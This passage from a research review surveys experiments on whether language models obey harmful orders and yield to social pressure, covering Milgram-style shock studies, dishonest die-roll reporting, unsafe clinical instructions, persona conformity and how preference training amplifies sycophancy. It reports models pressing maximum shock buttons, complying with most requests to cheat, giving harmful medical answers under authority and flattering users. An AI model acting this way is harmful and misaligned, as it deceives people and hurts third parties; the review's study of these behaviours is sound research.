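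The model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new scenario. A participant reads aloud to a sleepy driver in a simulator and presses a button that submerges her chamber in water whenever she drives dangerously. Again, 75 of 100 participants obeyed to the end. This makes it unlikely that the model was recalling Milgram's percentage, although the new story kept the structure of the old one, including a victim who protests after 20 punishments and falls silent after 22.

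These figures measure the model's predictions about people with those names. Nobody asked an assistant to press anything, so the 75 percent belongs with the results for assigned characters.

### Eleven models at a shorter panel

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) have the model play the teacher, "Alice", while scripted software plays the experimenter and the learner, Bob. The panel has 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30. Bob says "ouch" at the fifth, calls the seventh very painful, begs to stop at the ninth and goes silent at the eleventh. Alice must start each reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and can add comments. The experimenter insists after each of her first five refusals, and the sixth refusal ends the run.

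The experiment covered 11 open-weight models in eight conditions, with 30 runs of each model per condition. The condition closest to Milgram's keeps the model's comments in the conversation, makes no threat to shut the model down, and never inserts a button press that the model didn't choose. The table gives the results for that condition, except for the last column, which gives the results when the software deleted the comments.

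| Model | Runs reaching the last button (of 30) | Average highest button (of 12) | Runs reaching the last button, comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 28 | 11.9 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 10.4 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 9.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 8.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
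| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| All | 65 of 330 | 7.0 | 105 of 330 |

The models obeyed to the end in 19.7 percent of runs, less than a third of the human norm of 65 percent. Three models account for 63 of the 65 obedient runs, and six never obeyed to the end. If each model counts as one subject, the 95 percent confidence interval around the average reaches roughly 42 percent, well below the human norm. The average run stopped 58 percent of the way up the panel, compared with 90 percent for Milgram's average subject.

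The paper's abstract gives a different impression, stating that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". This is true if you count only each model's most obedient run, since nine of the 11 models reached button 10 or higher at least once in 30 attempts. But by Milgram's all-or-nothing count, the models obeyed in about one run in five, and in 800 of 2,640 runs (30 percent) across all eight conditions.

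Most of the obedient runs also involved less pressure than one might expect. The average number of prods shows that the experimenter never had to insist in Gemma's 15 obedient runs or in the single obedient runs of gpt-oss-120B and MiniMax. Only LFM2 regularly refused and then gave in, with about 53 prods in total over its 28 obedient runs. After a first refusal, the nine models other than LFM2 and gpt-oss-20B went less than one button further on average, however much the experimenter insisted. Milgram's prods apparently have little effect on most of these models, and the harm comes from models that don't object in the first place.

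The software may have overcounted obedience in some models. When a reply didn't contain a recognizable choice, the software discarded it and prompted the model again, up to ten times. It discarded 38 percent of gpt-oss-120B's replies and 40 percent of gpt-oss-20B's. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of these were refusals in the wrong format, but haven't verified this. If they are right, in some of gpt-oss-20B's 20 obedient runs the model refused and the software kept prompting it until it complied. The software also searched for the word "pressed" anywhere in a reply that didn't open as expected, so a sentence like "that button should not be pressed" would have counted as a shock.

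Other features of the design make obedience less likely. Bob complains early, whereas the learner in Milgram's standard version was silent until 300 volts. The prods also don't restart at each new button, unlike in Aher and colleagues' simulation, so a model that objects occasionally uses them up. On the other hand, 12 buttons give a model fewer chances to refuse than 30 would. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower obedience overall.

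### What the model sees of its own past

Deleting the comments, so that only the words PRESSED and REFUSE remained in the conversation, raised the number of obedient runs from 0 to 18 for DeepSeek V3 and from 15 to all 30 for Gemma. Software that runs AI agents often trims old messages in this way to save money or space, so the result matters outside the laboratory.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them. After a column of PRESSED entries, a model may write PRESSED again regardless of what is happening in the scene. Alternatively, a model's earlier remarks about Bob's pain may give it a reason to stop, which disappears when the software deletes them. Either explanation would account for the numbers in the table. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a condition that hides the model's past actions as well, which should reduce obedience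 if pattern continuation is the cause.

The conditions with inserted presses don't establish whether a pattern of earlier presses leads the model to keep pressing. When the software wrote PRESSED on the model's behalf at every other button and kept the comments, obedient runs rose from 65 to 101. But the model then had only half as many chances to refuse, which would raise the count even if the pattern had no effect. The threat to shut the model down made almost no difference, with 61 obedient runs against 65.

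Of the Milgram-style experiments, this one comes closest to testing the ordinary assistant, because the role doesn't specify a temperament. It isn't a strict test of the unprompted assistant, since the model has a name and a job, and the software writes Alice's first few lines for it. The results suggest that the typical open model is less obedient than people, with a few striking exceptions.

### Agents told to imagine being human

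Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, reported a much higher figure in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. He described a digital version of Milgram's experiment for AI agents, which are models set up to take actions as well as answer questions. The agents included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agent went all the way to 450 volts in 79 percent of 80 runs.

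The agents knew that they were AI models. If one refused on those grounds, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human and continued. So the 79 percent mixes runs in which the assistant acted as itself with runs in which it played a human, and Ben-Zion didn't say how many runs needed the instruction. Without it, those runs would have counted as refusals, so the assistant's own rate is at most 79 percent and might be far lower. The procedure overrides "I can't do this, I'm an AI," which is arguably the most characteristic answer an assistant could give here.

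Ben-Zion was more struck by how the agents judged the shocks afterwards. When asked about their morality, the agents consistently rated 450 volts as worse than 300, and 300 as worse than 15. He concludes that they understood the act was wrong and did it anyway. The ratings do show that the agents didn't comply out of ignorance about electric shocks. But an agent that took the scene for make-believe would rank the voltages in the same order, so the ratings don't establish that the agents thought they were hurting anyone.

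### Agreeable teachers stop sooner

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) adapted Aher and colleagues' story, replacing the names with "The Teacher". In some runs, they added a line of adjectives describing the teacher as extremely agreeable or extremely disagreeable. They ran each version 50 times. The table shows the average level at which the teacher stopped.

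| Model | No traits | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 0.78 |

Several averages are above 30, although Milgram's panel had 30 switches. This is probably because Aher and colleagues' script has 36 stages, made up of 30 wrong answers that call for a shock and six correct ones after which the teacher moves on. On that scale, the learner starts pounding on the wall at stage 27, and Milgram's men would average 33. DeepSeek V3's teacher without traits therefore stops about where people do, GPT-4o's stops a few shocks earlier, and Llama's usually stops before the learner has protested. Llama's result is the least reliable because the model had trouble following such a long story.

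For GPT-4o the position score is (29.44 − 5.54) / (33.92 − 5.54) = 0.84. This formula uses average stopping levels instead of yielding rates, so the scores measure how far teachers went on average, not how many went to the end. They don't depend on whether the scale really has 36 stages. Wording does affect them. When Zakazov and colleagues rephrased the introduction and ran GPT-4o 20 times per version, its score was 0.70.

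In all three models, the teacher without traits obeys almost as far as the nastiest one. This baseline teacher is an unnamed person in a third-person story, so the result reflects how the model expects an average teacher to behave and doesn't show that the assistant has a nasty character. The panel also has a maximum, probably 36. DeepSeek's ordinary teacher already reaches 33.4, so a callous one can't go much further, while a kind one has plenty of room to stop earlier.

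The agreeable teacher obeys less here, which is odd given two other results. In a 2015 experiment by Bègue and colleagues, agreeable and conscientious human participants gave stronger shocks, whereas conscientiousness made no significant difference in the models. In Bose's line task, the agreeable persona conformed more than the disagreeable one.

An agreeable character faces different demands in the two tasks. In the line task, the only other people are the peers, and going along with them hurts nobody. Bose's persona was also described as loving group harmony. In Milgram's laboratory, one man gives orders and another gets hurt, and the teacher can't please both. The models' agreeable teachers sided with the learner. They worried about him, showed remorse and apologized for the shocks, and Zakazov and colleagues conclude that agreeableness serves as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the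 teacher is.

Real agreeable people may give more shocks because it is awkward to defy a man sitting in the room. A character in a text feels no awkwardness unless the model writes it in. Whatever the explanation, ranking the characters from meek to stubborn by their behavior in the line task would give the wrong order for the shock task. How yielding the assistant is, even compared with the same two temperaments, therefore depends on the task.

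Outside the story, GPT-4o produced nine safety refusals when the teacher had no traits, five when the teacher was least agreeable and one when the teacher was most agreeable. Bose's minimal-groups experiment likewise found the most refusals when the model had no persona. The numbers are small, though, and the agreeable teacher usually quit so early that the model had little left to refuse.

Zakazov and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet but dropped it because it kept apologizing and replying that it couldn't pretend. That was sensible for a study of personality prompts, but it removed the model that most persistently behaved like the ordinary assistant, so the averages make models look more obedient than they would with Claude's refusals included. The results can also change when a model is updated. Of two GPT-4o versions released three months apart, the newer was less violent overall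 and reacted more strongly to the agreeable description.

### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

None of the Milgram-style studies had people and models do the same task. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, with cheating in place of electric shocks. In the study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned more money, so the writers had a reason to ask for lies. GPT-4 and another 975 people acted as agents, and the human agents received a bonus for doing what the instructions asked.

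People and machines almost always followed instructions to be honest, but they differed when told to cheat as much as possible. People carried out these instructions 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent, according to Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, with 35 percent going to the Red Cross as a tax. People complied with instructions to cheat fully 26 percent of the time and the model 61 percent.

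The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave models the instructions written for people and gave people those written for models. This ruled out the explanation that people write more persuasive instructions for machines. The gap also appeared with models other than GPT-4. On die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

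The researchers' explanation is that a person who lies has to live with having cheated, while a machine has no such moral burden. That fits the human results, since many people gave up a bonus to stay honest. For the machines, another part of the same study suggests a more specific explanation. Köbis and colleagues added one of three warnings to the system prompt or the end of the user's message: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a note that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting.

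Warnings generally reduced cheating, but the flat ban at the end of the user's message worked best. If the models had cheated because they didn't notice it was wrong, the note about dishonesty should have worked nearly as well. The ban is an order, and it is also the last thing the model reads. So the models may have been obeying both times, first the person who wanted lies and then the ban on lying. GPT-4 was the easiest to dissuade, and Köbis and colleagues suspect that later models were more strongly tuned to please users.

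Like people, the models complied less when cheating took money from a charity. But they still complied more than twice as often as people, though the request was plainly dishonest. The likely difference from the shock panel is how the harm looks. Post-training teaches models to refuse violence, and an order to electrocute someone is obviously violent, while putting a false number in a report resembles an assistant's ordinary clerical work.

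### Unsafe clinical orders

In medicine, a harmful order can look like routine paperwork. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested 20 models on about 10.1 million clinical decisions. Some were invented cases with a safe and an unsafe option. Others were real discharge recommendations, rewritten to include an unsafe request that contradicted them. Each case came either in a neutral version or with one of six kinds of pressure based on Milgram's work, including an authority's order, an assurance that someone else would take responsibility, urgency and a threat.

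The neutral version separates obedience from ordinary clinical mistakes. Harmful answers were least common in that version and most common under authority and transferred responsibility, so the kind of pressure Milgram studied does push models toward harm. The study's overall figure of 11.7 percent harmful answers combines neutral and pressured cases, and runs with and without a reminder to check or escalate unsafe orders, so it doesn't measure how often models yield to pressure.

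The reminder reduced the models' rate of harmful answers from 10.6 to 7.2 percent in the invented cases and from 46.6 to 24.5 percent in the discharge cases. It lowered the rate under every kind of pressure but didn't change how the kinds of pressure ranked. Since no doctors or nurses worked through the same cases, the study can't show whether the models are more or less obedient than people.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make an unsafe request of another and varied which of them had the higher status. The lower-ranking agent was more likely to comply, as people are, even though its rank was only part of a role. The test counted a wide range of requests as unsafe, including one for a dirty joke. Every agent had a rank, so the study offers no comparison with an unranked assistant. But most assistants routinely take requests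 from a user, and if models treat that as a junior position, the effect would apply to them even without a persona.

### When the scene may be fiction

Milgram's subjects had felt a sample shock from the machine, while a model only reads a sentence about the shocks. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that their models thought the shocks "were or could have been real", and Ben-Zion says that his agents believed the last shock was lethal, but neither reports measuring that belief. A model that takes the scene for a story may press the last button because the story seems to call for it. In one of Aher and colleagues' records, Mr. Tran "breaks character" before he refuses to go on, as if he had been acting.

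If the model is only telling a story, its obedience is weak evidence that it would hurt anyone. Its refusals are weak evidence too, because a decent character in a story would also stop. They cluster at the point where the learner starts to protest, but a competent writer would put the crisis there as well. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it couldn't pretend, it was declining to play the part, which reveals little about what it would do if it took the orders to be real.

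Disbelief can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 never reached the last button when its comments stayed in the conversation, but reached it in 18 of 30 runs when they were removed. The laboratory, the buttons and Bob's pleas were the same in both conditions, and equally believable. If the comments made the scene seem more real by reminding the model of Bob's suffering, then its belief would depend on its own remarks, and it would make little sense to ask whether it "really" thought the shocks were fake.

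A simple control would be to run the same scene with an added sentence saying that nobody is in the next room. If obedience jumped, the possibility of real harm must have influenced the model's earlier responses. If it stayed the same, the model either treated the scene as fictional from the start or obeyed regardless of the harm. Neither Pihlakas and Dagohoy nor Zakazov and colleagues included this control.

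The problem is smaller when the harmful act is itself text. When a model outputs PRESSED, no shock happens, but when it misreports a die roll or gives bad discharge advice, the false report or bad advice is real whatever the model makes of the situation. A model could still suspect a test and behave differently outside it. Even so, GPT-4's 93 percent compliance with requests to cheat, more than double the human rate, is better evidence of how an assistant handles a bad order than any count of imaginary button presses.

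## Experiments that assign age, gender, race or culture

Telling a model that it is a woman or a Black person changes how often it yields by a few percentage points, while a sentence about its temperament can change it far more. The unprompted assistant usually yields about as often as the models given these demographic personas, although on one task Google's Gemini yielded less often without a persona than with any of nine personas.

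An experiment can compare the unprompted assistant with demographic personas only if it runs both on the same task, and several of the Asch-style and Milgram-style studies leave one out. Soffer and colleagues had a baseline without group labels but never assigned an age, gender or race. Aher and colleagues gave their simulated teachers titles and surnames, which suggest a gender and sometimes an ethnicity, but had no nameless teacher for comparison. Zakazov and colleagues included a teacher without traits, but their other teachers differed only in temperament.

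### Two agents who disagree

*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) compared demographic personas with a no-persona control, but used a single partner instead of a majority. Two copies of a model started from opposite positions, read each other's reasoning and then answered again. The partner had no persona. The agent under test had either no persona or a system prompt that assigned it one of five genders or four races and told it to mirror that persona's "knowledge and abilities". The models were 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which are well behind current systems.

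In the problem-solving task, the two agents disagree about one of 455 graduate-level science questions, and the tested agent starts with the right answer in half the cases. In the persuasion task, the tested agent supports or opposes one of 854 claims about social and political issues, and its partner argues the other side. Models generated the opening answers and arguments in advance, so every persona starts with the same text.

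Li and colleagues report insistence, the percentage of cases in which the agent does not adopt its partner's position. The yielding rate is 100 minus insistence, and the position score then shows where the assistant falls among the nine personas.

| Task and model | Lowest persona (%) | Highest persona (%) | No persona (%) | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving, GPT-4o | 78.7 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 0.53 |
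| Problem solving, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1 | 58.3 | 40.8 | −0.72 |
| Problem solving, DeepSeek V3 | 52.6 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 1.28 |
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 63.0 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.0 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 0.86 |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 0.92 |

The gap between the most and least pliable personas ranges from 4 to 10 percentage points. In persuasion, the assistant falls inside the personas' range in all three models, toward the pliable end. In problem solving, it falls in the middle for GPT-4o and outside the range for the other two. DeepSeek's score of 1.28 means little, because the assistant's rate is only one point above the highest persona's and each rate has a margin of error of about three points. Gemini's result is harder to dismiss, because its assistant yielded seven points less often than the most stubborn persona and more than 17 points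 less often than the most pliable one.

These problem-solving rates include cases in which the agent switched from a wrong answer to a right one, which hardly shows a lack of independence. Counting only the cases that started with the right answer is closer to Asch's measure. On that count, GPT-4o without a persona yields in 76.3 percent of cases, within its persona range of 72.3 to 81.1 percent, for a score of 0.45. DeepSeek moves back inside its range, with a score of 0.77. Gemini stays outside its range, with a score of −0.66, because it gave up 27.9 percent of right answers without a persona and at least 36.5 percent with one.

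The instruction to mirror a persona's knowledge may explain the Gemini result, since an ordinary person who disagrees with someone about particle physics has good reason to defer. But Gemini deferred more often with a persona even though its accuracy when working alone changed by an average of only 0.8 points for the gender personas and 1.9 for the racial ones. It may have been acting out a layperson's lack of confidence, or the persona may have weakened a habit, instilled by post-training, of standing by its answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and testing a persona such as "a physicist" would have helped.

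No people did either task, so there is no human norm to compare the agents with. Asch's 37 percent can't substitute for one, because his students could see the right answer, whereas these agents received an opening answer to a very hard question and then read a reasoned case against it. In the persuasion task, Li and colleagues also told the agent to state its position without giving reasons, because Gemini and DeepSeek otherwise almost never changed position in one round. The levels therefore depend heavily on the set-up, and only the comparison between personas and control is informative.

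Gender and race may also be the wrong characteristics to vary for finding the full range. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) found that age had large effects on the cultural values that personas express. Elderly Saudi personas scored 27.4 points higher than young ones on power distance (the acceptance of unequal authority) and 57.6 points lower on individualism. American personas showed a similar pattern, and the age gap in individualism was about as large as the gap between the two nationalities. Since people in collectivist countries conform more in the line task, an elderly persona might well conform more than any of Li and colleagues' nine personas. However, a persona that endorses deference in a questionnaire can still stick to its answer under pressure.

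### The partner's persona matters more

Li and colleagues then gave both agents personas and measured a pairwise conformity rate, the share of cases in which an agent with one persona adopts the stance of an agent with another. Each pair has two rates, because a "man" agent may adopt a "woman" agent's stance more often than the reverse. For gender personas in the persuasion task, the rates ranged from 59.8 to 73.9 percent in GPT-4o and from 33.3 to 52.4 percent in Gemini. In DeepSeek, "man" agents adopted the stance of "woman" agents in 78.8 percent of cases, and "trans woman" agents adopted the stance of "non-binary" agents in 71.8 percent.

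The spreads of 14 points in GPT-4o and 19 in Gemini are at least twice as wide as those from changing only the yielding agent's gender. The pairwise rate varies more because it combines how readily one persona yields with how persuasive the other is to the model. Li and colleagues measured persuasiveness separately by having an assistant without a persona face partners who made identical arguments under different labels. GPT-4o came to agree with 66.4 percent of White persuaders and 78.7 percent of Asian ones, compared with 67.9 percent of unlabelled ones. Gemini came to agree with 34.6 percent of White persuaders and 47.5 percent of Black ones.

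In these two models, the partner's label changed how often the assistant yielded more than giving the assistant its own persona did. This makes it hard to give the assistant a fixed place between meek and stubborn characters, because relabeling the partner can shift its rate by more than the full range across personas, with no change to the assistant itself.

Agents also yielded more to partners who shared their persona. With racial personas in the persuasion task, Gemini's rate of yielding averaged 46.0 percent for matching pairs and 33.7 percent over all pairs. Soffer and colleagues' group labels had a similar effect, and people show it more strongly. In the 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, participants went along with a wrong majority 58 percent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another.

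### Which person the assistant sounds like

Another approach is to compare the assistant's own answers with those it gives for characters of different identities, to see which they resemble. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) used 100 short scenes about two characters, Alex and Blake. In half of them, Blake has power over Alex, for instance as a supervisor who must approve a presentation. Five small chat models wrote Blake's reply, first with no demographics given and then with various pairings of identities, such as a Hispanic Blake and a white Alex.

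To compare two replies, Tan and Lee used a separate model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between replies *a* and *b* is:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two replies whose arrows point the same way have a distance of 0, and two whose arrows are at right angles have a distance of 1. For example, in two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 and their product is 0.8, so the distance is 0.2.

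Tan and Lee averaged the distances over all the scenes to find the identities that changed Blake's reply the least. The able-bodied identity was closest to the version without demographics in all five models. The middle-aged, native-born and atheist identities were each closest in four models, and the white, centrist and average-looking identities in three. Tan and Lee call this combination a "default persona" and describe it as male, but male was closest in two models and female in two.

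The finding describes the assistant less well than it seems to, because the version without demographics is still Blake, a character whom the scene may already describe as meticulous and averse to risk. The closest persona may also simply be the one with the least informative label. Writers seldom mention that somebody is able-bodied or native-born, and adding such a label gives a model little information. The label "old" gives it much more. In Gemma 2's replies, for example, an old Blake started calling a young Alex "honey" and "kid".

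Even a sound measure of how similarly two replies are worded wouldn't show whether both speakers yielded. If one speaker answered Asch's question with "I agree with the others, it's line B" and another with "I can't agree with the others, it's line A," the replies would share a subject and most of their words. The distance between them would probably be small, but only the first speaker would have given in. Conversely, a reply from an old Blake who says "honey" but makes the same decision as before will be measured as more distant. Tan and Lee acknowledge that cosine distance can miss bias that depends on context. They add a separate rating of how helpful, honest and harmless each reply is, but that rating doesn't record who gave way either.

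Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. If the assistant yielded to pressure as a white person would, its rate should be close to the White persona's. In Gemini, the White persona was the furthest of the four racial personas from the assistant on both tasks, with a gap of 17.5 points in problem solving. Tan and Lee didn't test Gemini, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show that similar wording is a poor predictor of how closely a persona's rate will match the assistant's.

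### Profiles of real participants

If assigning demographics made a model behave more like people, the range of results across personas would be a better stand-in for human variation, and the plain assistant would look like an outlier. Four relevant studies include human data for comparison, but none measures yielding to a wrong majority or a harmful order, so they can only show whether personas make models more humanlike in general.

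*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It reran 12 classic studies on ten models, using four versions of the prompt and keeping everything else the same. The first version gave the model no identity, the second told it that it was a human participant, the third added demographics drawn from the original sample, and the fourth added a life story. The main score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists, and a perfect imitation would score close to 1.

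Averaged over the ten models, the score was 0.38 with no identity, 0.37 when the model was told it was a human participant, and 0.42 with either demographics or the life story. Nine of the ten models improved when demographics replaced the blank prompt, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Demographics seem to help, but they close only a small part of the gap to people, and telling the model that it is human doesn't help.

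*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of fairness, supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,017 adults watched one player split 30 points with another. They could wipe out the first player's earnings, but doing so took up to nine of their own ten points. For each of four models, the researchers then created 1,017 agents, each with the age, gender and five psychological scores of one real participant, and ran the agents again without these profiles. The link between reported emotion and punishment was closer to the human pattern with the profiles than without. The paper states this result in words and leaves the details to a supplement.

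Even with profiles, the odds that an agent would punish were about 12 times the human odds for OpenAI's o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek R1, and the price affected the models' decisions less than it affected people's. The profiles also included scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice, which may have influenced the results more than age and gender did.

Removing the profiles had a more visible effect in a study of group leadership. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) put 748 people into groups of four to discuss how to survive at sea. The members rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and then elected a leader. In some groups, members saw each other's names and pronouns, while in others they saw only aliases such as "Bear". Each simulated member received a real participant's profile, read the discussion from that participant's group, and gave its own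 rating and vote.

When names were visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the human group 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. GPT-4.1 mini also beat chance. For both models, the match was weaker when aliases replaced the names and disappeared when the agents also lost their own profiles. Because the version without profiles used the alias groups, its results should be compared with the alias results rather than the 46 percent. Claude Haiku 3.5 matched the human choice above chance only with aliases, mainly because it picked more competent leaders than people did when it saw the names.

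The ratings allow a rough comparison between each model without a profile and its personas. With aliases, Gemini's male personas rated their willingness to lead at 6.7 on average and its other personas at 5.5, but without a profile the model's average was 7.6. GPT and Claude also rated themselves higher without a profile than the average persona of either kind, while Gemma 3 rated itself lower than both. The higher ratings from three of the four models fit poorly with the idea that the assistant is meek.

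Individual personas still fell on both sides of these averages. The standard deviation of Gemini's ratings was about 2.5 with profiles and under 1 without, compared with about 3 for people. Qian and colleagues tell the model in their prompt template that it is simulating a human crowd-worker, and they describe removing only the participant's details for the control. Their control is therefore probably an anonymous human rather than the ordinary assistant.

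Personas may make models look more human partly by making their answers more varied. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a color. Some could give any answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

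| Pairing | Any answer (%) | Trying to match (%) | Trying to differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

Personas with the human participants' characteristics lowered the models' agreement in all three conditions, bringing it closer to the human figures. Pairing different models also had this effect without any personas, so the improvement may come more from variety than from portraying people accurately. But variety alone isn't enough on other tasks. When Liu, Shang and colleagues drew each answer from one of their ten models at random, with no identity in the prompt, the score was 0.27, lower than for any of the ten alone.

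### Stereotypes in the yardstick

A demographic persona may behave like a stereotype of its group. If so, the distance between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring personas measures the model's stereotypes, and a position score compares the assistant with those stereotypes instead of with plausible people.

There is good evidence that models caricature the personas they are assigned. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. The texts for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied and used more words that set the group apart from a white or male reference group. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other racial group. *Veracity labels flip the emotional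 tone of language models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models sometimes gave an opinion stereotypical of the persona's group instead of the one the prompt had asked for.

Caricature can make the range of simulated behavior too wide or too narrow. Exaggerated differences between groups would widen it, making the assistant more likely to fall inside. Uniform answers within a group would narrow it, because any real group includes both stubborn and pliable people. Liu, Shang and colleagues suggest that their agents behaved like "the participant they expect" and missed the mixture found in a real sample.

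Li and colleagues' yielding rates show little sign of the stereotype that men are stubborn and women accommodating, which would predict more yielding by women throughout. In problem solving, "man" yielded slightly more often than "woman" in all three models. In persuasion, "woman" yielded slightly more in GPT-4o and Gemini. None of these gaps exceeds 2.6 points. Li and colleagues connect the greater yielding of men and White personas in problem solving to the theory that people with more resources can trust others at less risk. But the gender gaps are so small that they may be noise.

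The more practical problem is that results may depend on how the prompt is worded. Lutz and colleagues found fewer stereotypes when a prompt conveyed identity through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or through a short interview, than when it stated the group outright. Li and colleagues stated it outright, so their ranges might shift if the prompts used names. However, when Liu, Shang and colleagues paraphrased their prompts without changing the information, the match with people changed by at most 8.8 percentage points, while changing the kind of identity shifted it by more than 32. Using a name instead of stating the group is more than a paraphrase, because it changes which facts the model receives and how directly.

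The objection mainly weakens the claim that the range of scores across personas represents people. It matters less for locating the assistant among the characters a model can play, because stereotyped characters are among them. The bigger problem there is that the range is narrow, at only four points for DeepSeek in problem solving.

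## Yielding before and after post-training

Every assistant in the experiments so far had gone through post-training, so those experiments can't show whether post-training caused the yielding. To find out, researchers have to put the same pressure on an assistant and on its base model. In such comparisons, the difference between the two depends on the kind of pressure. Assistants conform less to a wrong majority than their base models do, and most larger ones are also less likely to adopt a wrong opinion that appears in the question. But assistants often retract a correct answer as soon as the user objects, which several base models rarely do.

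### How preference training could reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the people who rate a model's answers. Suppose a user writes that Sydney must be the capital of Australia, and one answer agrees while another politely corrects the mistake. A rater who shares the belief, or who just likes the friendlier reply, picks the one that agrees. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) looked for this tendency in a set of Anthropic's preference data. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026), that study found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

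Developers then train a preference model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the gap between two rewards reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the preference model can learn to reward it even on questions that no rater saw.

Finally, the developers adjust the assistant to earn higher rewards without straying too far from its earlier behavior. In the formula that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, start from, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. A small β lets the model change a lot. Subtracting the reward for correcting the user from the reward for agreeing gives:

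odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp((reward for agreeing − reward for correcting) / β)

Suppose a model agrees 20 percent of the time before post-training (odds of 1 to 4), and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Under a standard preference model, that split implies a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, and the fully trained model agrees 94 percent of the time. If β is 1, it agrees 27 percent of the time.

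So a mild preference among raters can make the trained model almost certain to respond the way they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) formally analyzes this amplification under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The amplification also works in the other direction. If raters preferred corrections by the same 60 to 40 and β were 0.1, the trained model would agree less than 1 percent of the time. The explanation therefore depends on raters favoring agreement on balance, and it leaves open how much the base model already agreed with people.

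### Early measurements disagreed

The early evidence on that question, which Yao and colleagues review, is inconsistent. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, a tendency called sycophancy, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, but in their tests instruction tuning (post-training on examples of followed instructions) increased it. In 2023, a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

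Perez's tests gave the model a short biography of the user, followed by opinion questions. A base model continuing such a text may just be predicting what a person like the user would say next, which looks the same as flattery in the results. Factual questions are easier to interpret, because a model that can answer correctly but gives the user's wrong answer instead has clearly yielded.

### A unanimous majority

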